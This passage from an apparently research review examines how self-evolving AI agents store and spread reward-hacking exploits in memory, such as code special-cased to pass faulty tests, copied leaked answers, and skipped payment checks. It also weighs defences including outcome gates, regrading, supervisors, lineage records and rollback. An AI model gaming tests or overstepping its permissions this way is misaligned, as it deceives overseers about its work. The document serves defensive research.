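Hu and colleagues prove the same result for their chains of agents. A small exploit share shrinks if a/b is less than 1/R. Their b covers every passing submission except confirmed exploits, so it may include special-cased code as well as honest work.

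They estimated that exploits with a justifying comment had an R of 3.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems. A gate would have to bring a/b below about 0.29 to stop their growth. The table shows how some illustrative gates would affect this case.

| Exploits admitted | Honest successes admitted | R with gate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no gate) | 100% | 3.40 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.68 |
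| 10% | 30% | 1.13 |
| 40% | 95% | 1.43 |

A gate that admits 10% of exploits and 90% of honest successes turns the rapid growth of exploits into decline. Even if R were 6.34, the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, the gate would reduce it to 0.70.

If the gate catches just as many exploits but admits only half of the honest successes, the exploit share still shrinks, though more slowly. If it admits only 30% of them, the share grows again. In a memory that keeps all its old records, each tenfold increase in size would reduce the share to about 24% of its earlier value under the original gate and to about 48% under the gate that admits half of the honest successes. Under the gate that admits 30%, the share would rise by about 36%. The stricter gates also make the memory fill more slowly, so the agent must complete more tasks before new honest records dilute the old exploits.

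A reviewer that catches nearly all exploits can reject many honest successes without letting exploits spread. Vaid's AI reviewer approved only one of 172 exploits, or 0.6%. If a reviewer did equally well against the exploits in this example, they would spread only if it also rejected about 98% of honest successes, and the memory would become useless long before the rejection rate got that high.

A gate also blocks exploits that agents invent without an example. In the earlier case, where agents invented exploits at a rate of 1% and R was 0.625, the exploit share settled near 2.7%. With a gate that admits 10% of exploits and 90% of honest successes, the share settles near 0.12%. It falls about 22-fold because the gate limits both the invented exploits and the copies made from them.

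These calculations assume that the exploits a gate admits are no more persuasive than the ones it blocks. That is doubtful for an AI reviewer, which is most likely to miss a well-disguised exploit. Justifying comments raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's R above 1, so a reviewer could admit few exploits but mainly the kind that spreads. Hu and colleagues also assume in their derivation that the gate doesn't change how agents work. They recommend measuring θ₁ and u₀ over the whole process, including the reviews, when agents can revise and resubmit rejected work.

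### Exploits that the checker does not recognise

A gate can admit some types of exploit much more often than others, which the average fraction admitted doesn't show. If a gate blocks every known exploit but can't recognise a new one, then a is 1 for the new exploit and its R becomes R/b. Rejecting honest work then raises the new exploit's R above what it would be with no gate. An exploit with an R of 0.625 would normally become rarer, but if the gate rejects 40% of honest successes, R rises to 0.625/0.6, or about 1.04, and the exploit starts to spread.

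Developers can look for weaknesses before any agent finds them. Zheng and colleagues' system uses only a task's files and settings to trace how an agent's actions could influence its score. On three benchmarks, it found between 77% and 100% of the known chains of weaknesses that agents had exploited, compared with between 23% and 94% for an earlier scanner. These figures count only exploits that human reviewers had identified in past runs, so they are weak evidence of how well either tool finds new ones.

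Another safeguard is to have a reviewer read a random sample of stored successes. If 5% of records contain an exploit, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer must still recognise the exploit, and should sample hard tasks separately.

### Records already in memory

Fixing a checker does not change the labels it has already given. Suppose a memory holds 1,000 records, 100 of them with exploits, and the developer then installs a perfect checker. Right after the fix, an agent that retrieves four records at random still has about a 34% chance of seeing at least one exploit. The share of records with exploits falls to 1% only when the memory reaches 10,000 records.

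If the system saved each submission and can recreate its test environment, the developer can correct the old records by running the submissions through the improved checker and removing the success label from those that fail. Many records could lose the label. Rajan re-ran 873 trajectories from a set used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the original bug report.

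The improved checker needs testing too. When Rajan had a language model write tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct patch. Adding those tests unexamined would have removed the success labels from honest records, leaving exploits as a larger share of the records still labeled successful. Running each new test on a known correct solution before adding it catches this problem.

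A stricter check can't regrade a stored workflow or short lesson, because neither contains a submission. The system would have to record which trajectories each one came from, then delete or rewrite it if those trajectories fail the check.

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests stored lessons against new results. Each lesson comes with observable criteria, such as required steps and forbidden behaviours. If a run meets the criteria but fails the task, the system flags the criteria as possibly too loose. If a run breaks them but succeeds, it flags them as possibly too strict. It revises a lesson's criteria only if the new version predicts the outcomes of earlier runs at least as well as the old one. The agent succeeded on 95.3% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores.

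Ma and colleagues treat the environment's success labels as correct, which would be risky with a checker that sometimes passes exploits. If a lesson forbade an exploit and the exploit then earned a success label, the system would count this as evidence against the lesson. The rules against changing a lesson's core meaning might prevent the revision, but the recorded evidence would still favor it. It is therefore safer to fix the checker and regrade the old runs before using their outcomes to revise lessons.

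### Rejected exploits and forbidden methods

An outcome check controls which runs are labeled as successes, but agents may still copy a rejected exploit if they can read it, as many of Vaid's agents did. An obvious response is to keep rejected runs in a developer log that agents can't search, but Vaid leaves this to future research.

If the record of an accepted exploit has to stay visible, adding a note that the test was known to be faulty may help more than some other warnings. When Vaid added such a note, cheating fell from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna.

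Stricter outcome checks also can't detect a forbidden method that produces a correct result. In a telecom task that Zheng and colleagues describe, one agent built a working method from the data it was given, while another copied leaked answers. Both earned the same reward, and even a perfect comparison with the correct answers would not have shown which one had copied.

Developers can sometimes make the forbidden method impossible. Blocking internet access would have kept the second agent from downloading the answers, and a payment system can refuse any transfer the customer has not confirmed. A rule against sharing more of a patient's information than necessary is harder to build into software, because someone has to judge what is necessary in each case.

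## Changing what memory keeps and how agents read it

A bad record that gets past the checker stays in memory, where agents can retrieve it, until somebody changes it. Developers can still change how an agent reads a record before acting on it, stop the system from retrieving it, or have the system log where each lesson came from so that they can find the copies later. Nearly all of these remedies require knowing that a record labelled a success is bad, and the memory itself doesn't supply that knowledge.

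### Letting agents correct their own memory

The mildest remedies leave the records unchanged and ask the agent to read them more carefully. A reminder to treat memories as references had inconsistent effects, and nobody has shown how much TAME's trust notes contributed to its results. A correction tool goes further by letting the agent rewrite a retrieved record before acting on it, but this works only if the agent can tell that the record is wrong and knows how to correct it.

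Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a safety prompt with a correction tool in *MemEvoBench*. The benchmark has 108 advice cases in seven fields, including health, finance and privacy, and 83 workflow cases in which the agent uses tools such as email. Each case has a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries. The misleading advice is mostly accurate but leaves out a caveat or generalises too far, such as a note that recommends a painkiller with no warning about who should avoid it. The misleading workflows describe past runs that finished the job but included an unsafe step, such as sharing a document without verifying it.

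Each case has three rounds of related requests, and the system adds the agent's response to memory after each round. The researchers ran every case with and without feedback from a simulated user who praised shortcuts and complained about safe responses that took time or effort. An AI judge decided whether each response was unsafe.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in round three without feedback, followed by the percentage with feedback. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

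| Model | Advice, no defence | Advice, safety prompt | Advice, correction tool | Workflows, no defence | Workflows, safety prompt | Workflows, correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.8 / 94.4 | 82.4 / 94.3 | 76.0 / 82.4 | 89.2 / 91.6 | 89.2 / 92.8 | 80.7 / 81.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 79.6 / 84.4 | 61.1 / 72.3 | 25.9 / 41.7 | 84.3 / 89.2 | 84.3 / 89.2 | 78.3 / 85.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.9 / 83.1 | 45.4 / 53.7 | 16.7 / 26.9 | 83.1 / 90.4 | 84.3 / 85.5 | 70.0 / 81.7 |
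| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 / 89.0 | 50.0 / 62.0 | 43.0 / 61.0 | 84.3 / 94.0 | 81.7 / 89.1 | 73.5 / 85.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 / 90.0 | 52.0 / 65.0 | 34.0 / 49.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 | 90.4 / 92.8 | 90.4 / 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 / 94.0 | 79.0 / 84.3 | 61.1 / 76.9 | 91.6 / 91.5 | 89.2 / 90.4 | 86.7 / 89.2 |
| GPT-5 | 59.0 / 78.0 | 46.0 / 65.0 | 22.0 / 46.0 | 69.2 / 87.0 | 72.2 / 77.2 | 63.0 / 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 / 80.0 | 32.0 / 66.0 | 14.0 / 30.0 | 84.3 / 85.5 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 62.7 / 74.7 |
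| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0 / 77.0 | 43.0 / 64.0 | 26.0 / 35.0 | 82.7 / 87.5 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 75.9 / 77.1 |
| Average | 75.2 / 85.5 | 54.5 / 69.6 | 35.4 / 49.9 | 84.3 / 90.1 | 83.4 / 87.0 | 75.7 / 81.9 |

On advice, the correction tool worked better than the safety prompt for every model, though by very different amounts. Without feedback, it cut Qwen3-235B's unsafe rate from 76.9% to 16.7%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 89.8% to 76.0%. On workflows, the safety prompt made almost no difference, and the correction tool lowered Qwen3-235B's rate only from 83.1% to 70.0%.

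Feedback that rewarded shortcuts weakened every defence. When GPT-5 had the correction tool, this feedback raised its unsafe rate on advice from 22% to 46%. Most models also became worse at spotting misleading entries as the rounds went on, so an agent may be least able to clean its memory when cleaning is most needed.

Small differences in the table may be noise. The feedback arrives only after the first response, so first-round results with and without it should match. Most nearly do, but GPT-5 with the safety prompt was unsafe in 62.0% of first-round workflow cases in one condition and 49.4% in the other. Qwen3-235B's 13-point improvement on workflows is about as large as that gap. The average improvement of nearly nine points across the nine models is firmer evidence that correction helps a little on workflows.

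Xie and colleagues had a language model write the misleading memories, and people then reviewed them. The results therefore show how agents handle bad memories, but not how often agents would form them from their own work.

### Why correction helped so little with workflows

One reason is that memory caused few of the workflow failures, so correcting it could prevent few of them. Qwen3-32B was unsafe in 89.2% of third-round workflow cases both with and without memory, and Qwen3-Next-80B was slightly worse without it. Memory mattered much more for advice, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe in 21.2% of third-round cases without memory and 55.0% with it.

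The advice results also overstate what correction alone achieved, because agents could search the web in the advice cases but not in the workflow cases. Qwen3-Next-80B's unsafe rate was 25.9% with the correction tool, compared with 64.8% without any memory. Undoing the damage from bad entries could hardly have brought the rate below the no-memory figure, so something else must have helped, probably web search or the correct entries in the memory.

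When Xie and colleagues repeated the test with A-MEM, a more structured memory system, the correction tool made results worse in some workflow cases. For example, it raised Qwen3-32B's third-round rate from 72.3% to 84.3%.

A stored exploit would be harder to correct than bad advice. If a memory claims that coffee cures headaches, an agent can look up medical guidance that contradicts it. But a record of code that special-cased a test may contain no false statements, since the code did pass and the system did accept it. To correct the record, an agent would have to notice that the original instructions forbade the method, and distillation may have removed those instructions.

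### Supervision from outside

A separate model can look for problems that the agent overlooks or has no reason to report. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a supervisor to AZR and R-Zero, two systems in which a model trains itself by inventing and solving tasks. The supervisor reads the task, the plan, the reasoning, the answer and the verifier's result. It points out errors and risks without supplying solutions, and a summary of its comments goes into the prompt for the next training step. This adds to the judging step and changes what the model reads before it acts again. The supervisor is useful only if it has access to the work in progress and can recognise what is wrong with it.

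The researchers then tested the trained models for memory-induced reward hacking with Shao and colleagues' benchmark, in which a memory of user ratings can lead the agent to make bad decisions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model avoided such decisions.

| System and model | Before self-training | After self-training | With a fixed safety prompt | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
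| AZR, Coder 3B | 53.7 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| AZR, 7B | 56.1 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| AZR, Coder 7B | 58.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| AZR, Coder 14B | 73.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| R-Zero, 4B | 56.1 | 29.3 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, 8B | 61.0 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |

Self-training reduced resistance in five of the six models, and the supervisor recovered at least part of the loss in all five. The gains were large for R-Zero and mostly small for AZR. All the published rates are multiples of about 2.4 percentage points, which suggests that the test had 41 cases. If so, the gain was two cases for the 14B model and 16 for the R-Zero 8B model.

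The supervisor's instructions may also have revealed too much about the test. They describe reward hacking as overcompensating to satisfy past preferences, give unnecessary freebies as an example, and, in their advice on wording comments, mention an agent that refunded a user. These examples closely resemble the benchmark's customer-service cases, so the results are weak evidence that the supervisor would help against unfamiliar exploits.

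ANCHOR also supervises training, which changes a small model's weights rather than a store of past runs. Its comments on the verifier's results mattered most. Removing them worsened five measures of skill and safety by 14.3% on average, so the supervisor could be much less useful with a verifier that passes exploits.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, supervised an agent's memory directly. Their agents saved workflows while alternating between malicious tasks and related harmless ones. Each agent then did three harmless tasks in a new session, with only the saved workflows carried over. With two methods of saving workflows, one agent, OpenClaw, caused harm in 21.3% of these later tasks.

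SafeEvolve is a remedy that acts both when the system writes a workflow to memory and when it retrieves one. During writing, one model marks unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them, without adding any text. The system then ranks workflows by usefulness and risk, and retires those it has retrieved too often in tasks that ended in harm. This lowered the harm rate to 4.0%, but the agent completed 40.7% of the later tasks instead of 53.3%. A variant that tested each repaired workflow on harmless tasks kept completion at 52.0%, with a harm rate of 5.3%.

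Retiring workflows accounted for much of the lost work. Without retirement, the agent completed 60.7% of the 150 later tasks and caused harm in 5.3%. Retirement prevented two harmful outcomes, but the agent also completed about 30 fewer tasks. One likely reason for the lost work is that a harmful outcome counts against every workflow the agent retrieved, including the good ones.

SafeEvolve needs a signal that a task ended in harm. If an exploit passes the checker and nobody notices, its workflow gets no harm count and keeps its high usefulness score, so only the risk rating at the write step could hold it back.

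### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose the coding agent's developer learns that one stored run special-cased a faulty test, and deletes the run. By then the system has distilled a workflow for repairing failing tests from that run and two others that didn't cheat. Twelve later runs have retrieved the workflow, and three of them also special-cased a test. The system has also distilled a general strategy from two of those three.

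The deletion removes one of six items that carry the exploit. The workflow, the three copied runs and the strategy remain, and each can lead to more copies. The developer can't find them by searching for the original code, because the later runs special-cased different tests and the strategy contains no code.

In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), deleting a source record leaves any earlier summary untouched, because the system stores the summary separately. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets in conversations and had a language model write memories from those conversations. After they made only the original messages unreadable, an attacker with access to the storage could still recover 67 of the secrets, because the model had copied them into its memories.

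Ordinary memory systems do little about this. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six of them after a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a tool change. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still in use.

### What lineage records would have to contain

To find the other five items, the system needs a lineage record, which shows what each item came from. The system has to create this record at the write step, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. For every run, the record must list all the trajectories and lessons in the agent's prompt. For every workflow or strategy, it must list the source runs and any older lessons the distilling model was given. The system must keep these links when it merges or rewrites lessons. The record should also identify the checker and tests behind each success label, so that a developer who discovers a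 loophole can find every label that might depend on it.

The list of sources has to include records that the agent appeared to ignore. Ameur and colleagues prove that if the system counts everything the writer saw as a source, and the original inputs are independent of one another, a record can have influenced only its descendants. Listing only the sources that most resemble the output gives no such guarantee, because a model may take a detail from any source it saw. *LMLineage* (2026) estimates what share of each output sentence came from each source, and in a demonstration it traced a destructive command to a poisoned web page. Such estimates help an investigator decide where to look first, but a developer can't rely on them to find every copy.

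A few missing links between stored items can leave many affected items in use, because losing one link can hide everything downstream of it. MemoRepair, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, withdraws every recorded descendant of a bad item. With complete links, it left none in use. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did.

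A complete record has the opposite problem, because it identifies far too much. Suppose a memory holds 100 records, one of which contains an exploit, and each new run reads five records at random. If a fraction y of the memory descends from the exploit, the next run joins the descendants with probability

1 − (1 − y)⁵

which is about 5y while y is small. By the time the memory holds 1,000 records, roughly 70% of them would on average have the exploit somewhere in their ancestry. With the propagation factor of 0.625 used earlier, only about four would contain it. Deleting all the descendants would destroy most of the memory to remove four records.

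Lineage is more useful for finding lessons than for finding copied runs, because a developer can regrade copied runs without knowing their ancestry. Each workflow or strategy usually comes from only a few runs, so if some of them fail regrading, the system can withdraw it and rewrite it from the others. *AfterDeleteBench* tests a simple version of this, which retires every summary that drew on a deleted record and rebuilds it from the surviving records.

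Some of Vaid's agents discovered exploits separately. Even a perfect record can't connect such exploits, so deleting one would leave the others in place.

Lineage can also restrain an agent before anyone finds a fault. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an October survey, describes a test in which the memory stored a label stating what each source could authorise, and the system checked that label before acting. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. Such a label might have stopped the agents that treated permission for one coding chore as permission to skip checks on payments.

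Few systems keep good enough records to support these changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, found that 153 of 435 works covered the origins of stored information, mostly through fixed logs that can't support deletion or rollback. It found the least work on keeping track of those origins when a system condenses its memories, which is when a stored exploit is most likely to lose its context.

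### Rolling back

Rollback removes a bad record and tries to undo what the agent did because of it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built a system that starts from a failed run and a memory already diagnosed as faulty. It follows logged links from that memory to the claims, plans, tool calls and new memories that used it. It keeps anything that also has independent support, withdraws the rest, and reruns only the steps needed for a correct answer. The withdrawals change what the system can retrieve. The system needs both the diagnosis and a complete log of how the agent used the memory.

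In 150 test cases involving shopping, travel and customer support, the system produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. The system also kept every harmless memory. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. Rerunning fewer steps reduced model calls by 41.8% but apparently left more of the fault in place.

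The rule for withdrawing derived memories works better for false facts than for exploits. The system quarantines an unsupported memory only if it repeats a distinctive detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or identifier. A strategy of adjusting a program until the tests pass repeats no such detail, so it would stay active.

Rollback can't reverse actions outside the system either, such as sending a payment or a patient's records. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes MemTX, a system that reduces this risk by treating new memories as provisional and blocking irreversible tool calls that might depend on them. A developer could likewise keep new success records provisional until a slower review has finished, though the agent would have to wait longer to use what it had learned.

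Chen and colleagues drew on 683 papers and found plenty of work on screening, retrieval and blocking, but little on repairing the records derived from a bad one. None of the twelve groups of evaluations they compared tested rollback directly, and only two tested it in part. They count the correction tool in *MemEvoBench* as a local repair, because the benchmark doesn't check whether the original error survives elsewhere. They also recommend retesting after the agent resumes learning, since a repaired memory can acquire the same fault again.

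### Lost experience and risky warnings

Every thorough repair removes some useful experience. The loss depends heavily on how many sources go into each lesson. If a developer deletes a random fraction p of the sources, a lesson that drew on f of them survives with probability about (1 − p)^f. Ameur and colleagues found that deleting 1% of the turns in a conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four turns at a time. The memories written from four turns also led to better answers.

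If 1% of runs turn out to be bad, about 63% of workflows distilled from 100 runs each would need repair, compared with about 4% of those distilled from four runs each. Repairing workflows later therefore takes much less work if they are distilled from small batches.

Systems can rebuild many lost lessons from the surviving records, though this takes extra model calls. They recover more when a good replacement exists. On one set of tool-use tasks, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the repairable items after a deletion and 45.1% after a correction that supplied a new source. On a second set, the figures were 5.1% and 33.1%. A developer who finds an exploit in memory should add an honest solution to the same problem, if one exists, because only deleting the record leaves the system with less to rebuild from.

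Deleting a stored method also deletes the evidence that it was wrong. The selective deletion that Xiong and colleagues tested left no record of why an entry was removed, so an agent could rediscover an exploit and store it again. Chen and colleagues argue that a memory containing only successes lacks the refusals, failures and corrections that show where a method shouldn't be used, and they propose measuring how many of these a system keeps.

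An agent can learn an exploit from a stored warning about it, much as many of Vaid's agents copied code marked as rejected. If the warning is a note attached to the original code, agents can still see the method. The correction tool in *MemEvoBench* avoids this by replacing the old text, and the rollback system keeps withdrawn memories for auditors in a place that agents can't search.

A safer warning would describe the situation and the honest response without describing the exploit. For the coding agent, it could say that some tests in this project expect wrong values, and that an agent should report any test that a correct program would fail. An agent could follow that advice without learning how an earlier run got past the test. Nobody has compared this kind of warning with simple deletion in an agent that learns from its own memory.
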